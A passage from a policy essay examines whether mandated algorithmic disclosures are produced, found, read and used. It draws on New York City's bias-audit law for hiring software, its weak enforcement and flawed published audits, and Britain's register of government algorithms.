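# Do mandated public disclosures about algorithms get produced, read and used?

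## What disclosure laws are meant to do and how to test them

A disclosure mandate is a legal or binding administrative duty to publish specified information. The companies and public bodies it applies to are its covered parties. Such mandates are the reason American food packets carry nutrition facts and listed companies publish annual accounts. Legislators have recently extended them to algorithms. New York City requires employers to publish audits of some hiring software. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as large language models) to publish a summary of their training data, and a California statute, AB 2013, places a similar requirement on developers of generative AI. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the two training-data rules partly to academics who campaigned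 for "nutrition facts" for AI.

Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) observe in *Targeting Transparency* that governments tend to use disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies look impractical. A disclosure law relies on the people who read the disclosure to press for change, instead of directly telling an organisation what to do. For example, diners avoid a dirty restaurant, investors sell a company's shares, or neighbours protest outside a factory. If nobody reacts, an organisation that must disclose can comply in full without otherwise changing its behaviour.

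A disclosure mandate is meant to make information public without anyone asking for it, whether or not it flatters the publisher. If the information is missing, somebody has broken the law, provided that we know the law applied to them. Voluntary publication, by contrast, leaves the choice to the publisher, and many decline. Maricopa County in Arizona made hygiene grades optional for its restaurants, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online. Confidential reporting gives information only to the regulator, as when a bank has to give its supervisor figures that no customer will ever see. Release on request, under laws such as the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966, depends on an outsider who knows or guesses that a document exists and asks for it.

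### From publication to changed conduct

A disclosure must pass through six stages to do what legislators hoped. The covered party must produce it, outsiders must be able to find it, and it must be complete and accurate. Someone must then read it and use it, and the covered party must change its conduct as a result. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, describes the later stages as an "action cycle", in which users act on new information and disclosers notice and respond. Each stage has its own measure, though all of these measures are incomplete.

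Researchers can measure production by dividing the number of covered parties that have published by the number that should have. This measure treats an empty template and a thorough report alike, and a company that runs ten systems can count as having published when it has reported on only one. To test findability, people who do not know where the documents are search for them under a fixed time limit. The result depends on their skill and on the day they look, because they cannot tell a page that a company has moved from one it never made.

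Checking completeness means comparing each document with the items the law lists. Accuracy is harder to check because it requires evidence from outside the document. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled foods at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Shoppers could not have detected this from the packet. Shen and colleagues cite the 48% figure to criticize the use of nutrition labels as a model for AI, and add that the agency later stopped random sampling. Accuracy is even harder to check for AI training data, because an outsider who can only query the finished model can confirm very little about what went into it.

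Page views are the usual measure of reading, but they include visits by bots and by people who close the page at once. They also miss people who read a copy that someone else downloaded. Server logs like those for company filings in the United States allow a more detailed count, but few publishers release them. In surveys, people say they read more than they do.

The easiest way to measure use is to count academic citations. But this misses regulators who use disclosures to open inquiries and lawyers who use them to draft complaints, since they are unlikely to write journal articles about it. It also counts papers that cite a set of disclosures only to complain that nobody could work with it. To detect a change in conduct, researchers compare covered parties before and after the law with similar parties that the law did not cover. This method is reliable only if the two groups really are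 similar.

The stages do not always come in order. According to Fung and colleagues, some American chief executives told researchers that they first looked at their companies' total toxic pollution when legislation made them sign the reports. Some chemical companies cut their emissions before the press or the public had responded. A disclosure without outside readers may therefore have done some good, but it takes evidence to show that it did.

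### An example with 1,000 covered parties

Suppose a law requires 1,000 companies to publish a document, and 600 do. A diligent outsider finds 450 of the 600. Of those 450, 300 are usable, meaning complete, apparently accurate and in a form that allows comparison.

| Stage | Companies left | Share of the stage before | Share of all covered parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the law | 1,000 | n/a | 100% |
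| Published | 600 | 60% | 60% |
| Found by an outsider | 450 | 75% | 45% |
| Usable | 300 | 67% | 30% |

Fewer than a third of the companies end up supplying anything a reader could use, even though no single step looks disastrous.

Only someone who knows about the 1,000 could draw up that table. The outsider has only the 450 documents. Let N, the denominator, be the number of companies that should have published. The true compliance rate is 600/N, and the outsider's best estimate is 450/N, which is too low. That estimate would be 90% if N were 500, 45% if N were 1,000, and 9% if N were 5,000. The outsider therefore can't tell from the documents alone whether nearly all companies obey the law or nearly all ignore it.

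More searching may raise the 450 towards 600, but it gives no information about N. Looking for a document from each company on a list of 2,000 large companies does not help either, because it gives only a publication rate, which is 22.5% if all 450 documents come from companies on the list. The other 1,550 include some that broke the law and some that it never covered, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's hiring law, refers to this problem in its title. Some of the 450 documents may also come from companies that the law does not cover, since cautious companies sometimes publish when they have no duty to.

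A denominator has to come from outside the disclosures, such as from a licensing list or a legal threshold that outsiders can check. Los Angeles County, for example, inspects all of its restaurants, and its records listed 19,590 at the start of 1996 and 22,652 at the end of 1998. Where the county's rules require a grade in the window, an inspector can walk down the street and count the windows without one. Missing disclosures about software in a personnel department can't be counted this way, because the software isn't visible from outside.

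### Whether mandated disclosure can work

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, argue that mandated disclosure generally fails and that better drafting will not fix it. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they collected several hundred disclosure statutes from three American states and surveyed the research on whether such laws work. They say disclosure fails because too many things must go right. Legislators must pick the right information, disclosers must assemble it honestly and present it well, and recipients must read it, understand it and use it to reason about a decision they may never have faced before. If a disclosure had an 80% chance of passing each of six independent stages, for example, it would pass all six about 26% of the time. At 60% per stage, it would pass all six less than 5% of the time.

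They add that a single notice may be worth reading, but people receive hundreds, and each new scandal prompts legislators to add another or lengthen an old one. A disclosure law also lets legislators feel that they have dealt with a problem, and so drives out regulation that might have worked.

They bring considerable evidence. The US Truth in Lending Act, which Congress debated for eight years, makes lenders state the cost of credit as an annual percentage rate, but in one study 90% of consumers misunderstood how that rate relates to the interest rate lenders quote. Another study, of conversations between doctors and patients, found that 9% of medical decisions met its criteria for a fully informed decision. Their article accepted that very simple information sometimes helps, and it rejected the view that disclosure can never work. Four years later, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar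 2014) stated without qualification that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that the pair claim too much and leave out many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

Fung and colleagues also began as sceptics, but say they ended up pragmatists. In their view, disclosure works when people use the information as part of a routine they already have. The information must be valuable to them, easy to understand, and available in a suitable form when they make a decision. The same conditions apply on the other side, where a company responds only if it can see what its customers or critics are doing and has reason to care. Of the eight American policies examined closely in the book, only corporate financial reporting and restaurant hygiene grades score highly on both sides. The same account helps explain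 why other policies fail. For example, a law that requires employers to announce a factory closure sixty days ahead gives workers clear and important information, but only long after the employer has made the decision.

This theory is more useful than a flat verdict of failure because legislators can use it to decide what to look at. Its weakness is that fit with routines is easiest to see afterwards, when a policy will tend to look well fitted only if it worked. The two camps also disagree less than the titles of their works suggest. Both think that many mandates fail and that simplicity helps, but they differ over whether legislators can be trusted to design a simple disclosure and keep it simple.

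### Restaurant grades and privacy policies

For years both camps accepted Los Angeles County's restaurant grades as a success. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county voted to require every restaurant to display a letter grade from its latest inspection in its window. The rule took effect in January 1998, although cities within the county could choose whether to adopt it. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. They also found that restaurant revenue, which had not responded to hygiene scores before, was now about 5% higher with an A than with a B.

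The hospital figure mattered most because Jin and Leslie relied on the fall in admissions to rule out the possibility that scores had risen only because inspectors grew lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to more than twenty-five and found that the result did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, so admissions there were already falling. When they applied the original method to southern counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect. Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, defended their conclusion but conceded that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern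 California. A rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, reported that the effect disappears with just two more years of earlier data.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners read the grades and acted on them, but much weaker evidence that kitchens became cleaner. Inspectors may also have been lenient. Daniel Ho had earlier studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge*. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil founded, reports that he found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. By the standard of *Full Disclosure*, a policy is effective only if it advances its purpose, so changing what customers choose is not enough.

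Privacy policies are the familiar example of disclosure failing. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) estimates how much time Americans would need to read the policy of every website they visit, and what that time would be worth. It does not measure how much they read. The closest observations of actual reading are of online contract terms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study by Yannis Bakos and colleagues in which about 1 visitor in 1,000 scrolled through the terms, for a median of 29 seconds, on pages that averaged over 2,000 words. They also describe a software site, PC Pitstop, that hid a promise of $1,000 in its licence agreement. Nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

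Both theories predict this. A privacy policy is long, appears when the visitor wants to do something else, and seldom offers a choice beyond leaving the site. We therefore cannot use privacy policies to decide between the two theories, just as we could not use hygiene grades while both camps counted them a success. Both cases also involve ordinary people making their own decisions. They fit Ben-Shahar and Schneider's definition of their target as a standard notice that a discloser must give to someone who has to choose. Much of the disclosure that legislators now require about algorithms is not given to someone who has to make such a choice.

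### Readers who pass it on

An intermediary is a researcher, journalist, regulator, lawyer or campaign group that reads disclosures and passes on what matters. The first reason to care more about these readers than about the public is that reading disclosures takes a long time. In the example above, reading the 300 usable documents at half an hour each takes 150 hours. No job applicant or social media user will do that, but a researcher can do it in a month and publish the result for everyone.

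Intermediaries can also see patterns that no individual could. A borrower cannot tell from one refusal whether a bank discriminates. American community groups and economists found the pattern of discrimination in disclosed mortgage data, and could then press the banks, particularly when a bank needed approval for a merger. By contrast, Fung and colleagues note that the American policy requiring employers to post safety sheets on hazardous chemicals at work generally lacks intermediaries to explain the risks. In one study, workers understood only about 60% of the information on the sheets.

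Sometimes the intermediary moves the information to where people already look. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study run with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the lowest-scoring restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received an alert became less likely to receive another. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who are sceptical of disclosure, leave room for intermediaries. They argue that people facing a hard choice want advice more than data, and point to expert ratings and consumer magazines, which need someone to supply them with facts.

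Designing disclosures for intermediaries conflicts with designing them for the public. A diner wants one letter grade, while a researcher checking whether inspectors award grades fairly needs every inspection, with its date and violations. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho argues for releasing that detail so that intermediaries can examine how well a food safety programme works. A standard format also matters. Shen and colleagues recall that California's privacy disclosures, which had none, were described as "functionally useless". Weil and colleagues warn that intermediaries' aims may differ from those of the people they claim to represent, and a campaign group may read only the disclosures that suit its campaign. Intermediaries are also few, so they hardly show up in the usual statistics. A page-view counter counts a regulator about to open an investigation the same as a visitor who closes the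 tab after a second.

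## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city council passed it in late 2021, after several troubled years of trying to make the city disclose more about its own algorithms. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them on 5 July 2023.

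The reasoning behind the law resembles the case for restaurant grades. As Wright, Muenster and colleagues describe it in *Null Compliance*, job applicants would read the audits and use them to decide where to apply, which would give employers and software companies a reason to adopt fairer tools.

### What employers must publish

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to assess candidates for a job or promotion in the city. According to DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a job counts as being in the city if it is based at a New York City office at least part of the time, or if it is remote but attached to one. The law does not cover software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because the people it assesses have not yet applied.

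Each year the employer must obtain a bias audit, an independent calculation of how the tool's results differ by sex and race. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

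Under a convention in American employment law known as the four-fifths rule, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) generally regards a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring process puts a group at a disadvantage and needs further justification. This is a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether there was illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others.

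The employer must post a summary of the audit, or a link to it, in the employment section of its website. The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of its data, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the number of applicants, selection or scoring rate and impact ratio for each group. The groups are each sex, each race and each combination of the two, although the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool.

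Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess and explain how to ask for a reasonable accommodation, such as for a disability. It can appear in the job advertisement, on the website, or in a letter or email. Applicants with no grounds for an accommodation have no right to ask for a human decision instead.

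All of these duties fall on the employer, although most employers lease their software from a vendor and cannot see how it works. DCWP does not approve auditors and keeps no repository of the audits, so anyone who wants to read them all has to search the website of every employer that might have one. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. If a missing audit counts as a single violation, the employer would pay at most $547,500 a year.

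### How employers decide whether the law applies

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under DCWP's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way.

Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first gives the score half the weight in its decision, with a quarter each for a written test and an interview. The second gives all three equal weight. The law covers only the first company, though applicants to both would see the same web form. Consumer Reports points out in *New Research* that a hiring manager at the second company may in practice pay most attention to the score, and that it is not clear how anyone outside the company would find out.

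Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed the 46 comments that DCWP received on its final draft rules. Civil society commenters, including some of the researchers, repeatedly asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups asked the department to keep the test, and it did. People familiar with the rulemaking told the researchers that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

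### A search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tested what an applicant could find. They recruited 155 students from a lecture course at Cornell University, trained them for an hour, and asked them to look for audits and notices at 391 employers. The students spent no more than 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked everything the students flagged.

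| Employers | Number searched | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both a bias audit and a notice. Students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Some employers had put the documents in the website's footer, and others in a list of frequently asked questions or behind a drop-down menu. Students also struggled to tell bias audits from diversity reports, privacy notices and pay audits. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be bias audits actually were.

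Most of the employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers that a pilot search had already shown to have posted audits, which would raise the publication rate. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants.

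The researchers then wrote to the employers to ask whether they had missed anything, and 26 completed the survey. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers also learned of two audits that the students had not found. One company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing:

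- The employer does not use an automated tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It uses one and has decided that the law does not cover it.
- It accepts that the law applies but is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit and has decided that publishing it is too risky.
- It complies by sending its notices to applicants by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

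When an employer posts no audit, outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, for example by hiding a finished audit, or has no tool that the law covers. The researchers call this null compliance. The term describes what the public knows, and an investigator with legal powers might be able to find out whether a particular employer complies.

The 18 reports from 391 employers give a publication rate of about 5%, but the compliance rate could be much higher because the law may not cover all of these employers. If the 26 that replied to the survey were typical, about 45 of the 391 would consider themselves covered, and 18 reports would mean that 40% of those had published. But employers chose whether to reply, and outsiders cannot check an employer's claim that the law does not apply to it, so the number actually covered could be much larger than 45.

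It could also be smaller, since some organisations publish audits without having to. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Groves and colleagues searched for audits during the law's first months and found 19, including five from software vendors, who have no duties under the law.

### Audits that employers paid for and did not post

One of the seven explanations has some direct evidence. Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts who worked with the law. Wright and colleagues, in a companion study, report that several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The auditors also said that, in their experience, many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below the four-fifths line.

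These are anonymous recollections, and we cannot tell from them how many clients held back an audit. There is a record of one possible case, in which an employer removed its audit from its website before the Cornell search began. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to the researchers, and may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

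An employer whose audit shows a bad result has good reason not to post it, because posting would give the EEOC or a rejected applicant's lawyer figures that they would otherwise struggle to obtain. Wright and colleagues suggest that a company's lawyers may advise it that breaking Local Law 144 is less risky than supplying such evidence. The EEOC's first settlement over discrimination by hiring software, an age discrimination case, was for $365,000, less than the maximum fine for a year without an audit. But a company also has to consider how likely it is to pay either sum, and a city that relies on complaints will rarely discover an audit that nobody has posted.

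If employers do behave this way, the published audits make hiring software look fairer than it is and should contain few low ratios. The Cornell team did find few, with nine out of 386 below 0.8. But fair software would produce the same pattern, so we cannot tell from the ratios alone which explanation is right.

### What the published audits contain

The fullest collection of audits is in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities. The team gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They searched the websites of employers and auditors, and used the audits they found to look for others by the same auditors. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the documents and extracting their contents. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report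 may cover several tools or jobs.

Researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. The gap may overstate noncompliance, because much of that software may not meet the law's definition and some of the companies may not hire in New York City. Even this thorough search could not establish how many of the companies the law covers.

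Some audits disappeared while the team was collecting them. Employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. This is probably legal, since the law requires a summary of only the most recent audit, but it prevents anyone from comparing one year with the next unless someone has saved a copy. The team saved copies with an archiving service, but one report vanished before they had preserved it properly, so they left it out. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using the tools, failed to renew the audit or moved it.

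The date the employer began using the tool was missing from 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. Without it, a reader cannot check whether the employer had the tool audited before using it, which is the law's basic requirement. In 62% of the audits, the team could not identify the job the tool was used for. The law does not require that information, but a tool may treat applicants for a warehouse job quite differently from applicants for a legal job.

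Some audits provide no information about how the tool treats real applicants. The law permits auditors to use test data if an employer has too few past applicants for a meaningful calculation, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. DCWP asked auditors to explain where the data came from but set no other standards for it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with `random.uniform`, a Python function that returns a random number from a given range. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so with enough of them every group will have an impact ratio close to 1, however biased the tool is. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

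Gerchick and colleagues also found "silent duplicates", their term for identical results repeated without explanation. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, the bank Citizens and the retailer Burlington seemed to share some of the same calculations. DCI Consulting Group had audited the tools in all of these reports, which came from the vendor HireVue. This too may be legal, because an employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several companies if the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. But employers set different pass marks for the same tool, and a reader of a pooled audit usually cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted it.

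The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed described problems that readers of a finished report would not see. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though this auditor and others said they would never do so. Another recalled a client that had no data on its applicants' sex and assumed an even split, because the American population is about half male. DCWP forbids audits based on such inferred data. Several auditors had trouble getting any data from the vendors, some of which were reluctant to release sensitive or proprietary information.

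Companies still made broad claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not seem to report how many applicants were in each group. An online dashboard for another tool marked every result green, meaning "clear", based only on test data.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

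Many applicants decline to state their sex or race. The law lets auditors leave these people out of the impact ratios as long as the summary states how many there are. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 83% of audits were missing this information for some applicants, and several were missing it for far more applicants than they included.

To see how much this matters, take the earlier example and add 50 applicants of unknown sex. The women's ratio was 0.8 when 40 of 100 known women and 50 of 100 known men advanced. Gerchick and colleagues ask what would happen if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If s is the number of people selected from that group, n the number who applied and x the number of unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate must satisfy

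s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The women's selection rate is lowest if all 50 unknown applicants are women whom the software rejected, which makes it 40/150, or about 0.27. It is highest if they are all women whom the software selected, which makes it 90/150, or 0.6. Dividing both by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Women could therefore face a serious disadvantage or none when an audit reports a ratio of 0.8 for them. If the ratio were 1.2, the software would favour women, so they would become the reference group, with a ratio of 1, and the men's ratio would be 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

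Among the audits that reported the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the lower bounds calculated this way fell below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption, which is deliberately extreme, is unlikely to hold. If the unknown applicants instead divide between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% of the lower bounds fall below 0.8. In our example, 25 of the unknown applicants would then be women, and the ratio for women would lie between 0.64 and 1.04.

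The ratios are most uncertain for the smallest groups. Very few applicants identify as Native Hawaiian or American Indian, so if even a handful of applicants have unknown demographics, the ratio for these groups could take almost any value. Auditors often report no ratio for these groups because of the 2% exemption. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors also publish the selection rate of applicants with unknown demographics, which could help narrow the bounds on the ratios.

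### Why the two studies report different levels of bias

Nine of the Cornell team's 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, although their paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which does not match this count. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits.

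A complete audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations. An audit with one low ratio counts toward the 53%, even if the other 22 are above 0.8. The Cornell team found nine low ratios in 13 unique reports. These could have come from as few as one report or as many as nine, which would be 69% of the reports, so the result is compatible with a share of 53%.

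The samples also differ. The Cornell team had 13 unique reports from a sample of employers in the law's first months. Gerchick and colleagues had 116 audits from a period of sixteen months, including some that vendors had posted and some that repeated the same results. Of the individual breakdowns in these audits, such as those by sex or by race, 23% contained a ratio below 0.8, and none of those was by sex alone.

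In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. That is impossible under the law's formula, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Those auditors had divided by the rate of a less selected group instead. This makes every ratio larger, so some groups that appear to be above 0.8 would fall below it under the law's formula. Neither study can estimate the share of biased tools in the city, because both lack the audits that employers didn't publish.

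### Enforcement

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints. It asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. When Wright and colleagues published their study in 2024, they knew of no complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's line for complaints and enquiries, never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

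DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving such things as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the way companies had posted the results. One company may account for several violations, so fewer than 17 companies may have been at fault. Still, the difference suggests that DCWP did not review the companies very closely. According to DLA Piper, the department had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

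Timko and Schmidt describe the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which conducted the HireVue audits, and so have a commercial interest in the law. DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, closer reviews of audits and more use of outside technical expertise. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate all 17 potential violations.

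The department's review provides limited support for its claim about widespread non-compliance. All 32 companies it reviewed had published an audit, so the department could not have found an employer that failed to publish a required one. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to look for violations proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

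The city's approach may be changing. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division at the department. It counts algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an article in The Chief, a newspaper for the city's public employees, reports that Levine intends to enforce existing laws against technology companies. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk, but as of November 2026 there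 was still no sign of a fine under Local Law 144.

### Who has used the audits

There seems to be no evidence on how many job applicants have read a bias audit. Neither of the two main studies counted visits to the audits or surveyed real applicants. Indirect evidence suggests that very few people read them. Trained students who knew what to look for usually found nothing, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood the figures would have nothing to compare them with, since no law requires employers to publish how biased their human recruiters are.

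Lawyers could be more capable readers. Some auditors interviewed thought a bad result might support a lawsuit, but another pointed out that a harmed applicant who complained to the city would face a very heavy burden of proof. No lawsuit is known to have begun with a posted audit. Lawyers who advise employers have shown more visible interest. DLA Piper, for example, suggests that companies consider having outside counsel examine their existing audits in a confidential, legally privileged review before a regulator finds the gaps.

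Researchers are the main documented users of the audits. The Cornell team published an archive of what it found, and the ACLU and its New York branch have run a public tracker since 2023. Gerchick and colleagues turned the audits into a public, machine-readable dataset and used the experience to make ten recommendations, including a central repository. So far, researchers have used the audits mostly to assess the law, because the documents are too incomplete to show whether a particular employer's software discriminates.

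According to Timko and Schmidt, the 32 companies that DCWP reviewed came from lists that the Cornell and ACLU researchers had published. The department keeps no repository of the audits, and for this review it relied on these outside researchers to find the documents it was supposed to check.

Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that draws on New York City's and will apply to automated hiring tools from October 2027. It requires employers to notify applicants and employees about the tools but does not require bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

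The law may have had some effect inside companies, even without outside readers. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients had begun to document their AI systems and discuss responsible use. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good this way, because an employer that has to commission an audit must first work out what its software does and whether it needs that software. Something similar happened when American chief executives had to sign reports on their companies' toxic pollution. The company that stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs may be another example, but whether its applicants are better off depends on how fairly its human recruiters treat them.

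## British and Dutch registers of government algorithms

The British and Dutch governments each keep a public register of their own algorithmic systems, with a standard entry for each system, much like US agencies' inventories. New York City's bias audits, by contrast, are scattered across employers' websites. But British and Dutch public bodies largely decide which of their systems belong on the register, and outsiders have struggled to check those decisions.

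### What a British record contains

The British register uses a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the government first published in November 2021. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), now runs it.

Each record has two tiers, as an official explains in the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*. The first briefly describes what the tool does and why the public body uses it. The second covers the technical specification, the data, the risks and what the body has done about them, and how it bought the tool. This is one way to serve both the public and intermediaries, since a casual reader can stop after the first tier.

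The records cover a wide range of tools. Examples in the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) include Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency software that picks out garages that may be breaking the rules on MOT tests, Britain's annual vehicle inspections; Camden Council software that identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent; and the supercomputer that produces the Met Office's weather forecasts. Counting records gives each tool equal weight, although errors in some would do much more harm than errors in others.

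### Which bodies and tools need a record

The ATRS was voluntary for its first two years. The UK government made it mandatory for central government on 6 February 2024 and set out the details that December in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). All government departments must publish records, as must some of their arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that operate with some independence from ministers. These bodies are covered if they provide services to the public or routinely deal with it, as HM Land Registry and the prison and probation service do. The mandate does not cover local councils, though some publish records voluntarily.

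A covered party must publish a record for each tool, in use or on trial, that interacts directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions that affect people. A tool can meet this second test by sorting or scoring cases for an official who makes the final decision. The test is therefore broader than New York City's. Whether a tool needs a record depends on what officials use it for, as the government's own examples illustrate:

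| Technology | Needs a record | Does not need a record |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Digitising application forms for a public service | Digitising handwritten documents for an archive |
| Large language model | Summarising the public's responses to a consultation | Summarising a civil servant's meetings |
| Facial recognition | Checking a passport applicant's identity | Unlocking an official's work phone |
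| Statistical model | Choosing which patients to add to a pandemic shielding list | Estimating total demand for a service |

The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Officials consider how they would answer a request under the Act for a full record of the tool. If they would release all of it, they should publish it in full. If they would black out some parts, they can describe those parts in general terms or mark them "EXEMPT" and give a reason. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they should publish nothing.

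The government expects that last case to be rare. It also warns officials not to rely too heavily on commercial confidentiality, because companies that sell such tools to public bodies should be comfortable with this level of openness.

Readers can see when officials have marked part of a record as exempt, but when a tool has no record, they cannot tell whether it is secret, falls outside the rules or was forgotten. This is the null compliance that researchers found in New York, except that here the public knows which government departments are covered but not how many tools each one has.

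### How the government enforces the policy

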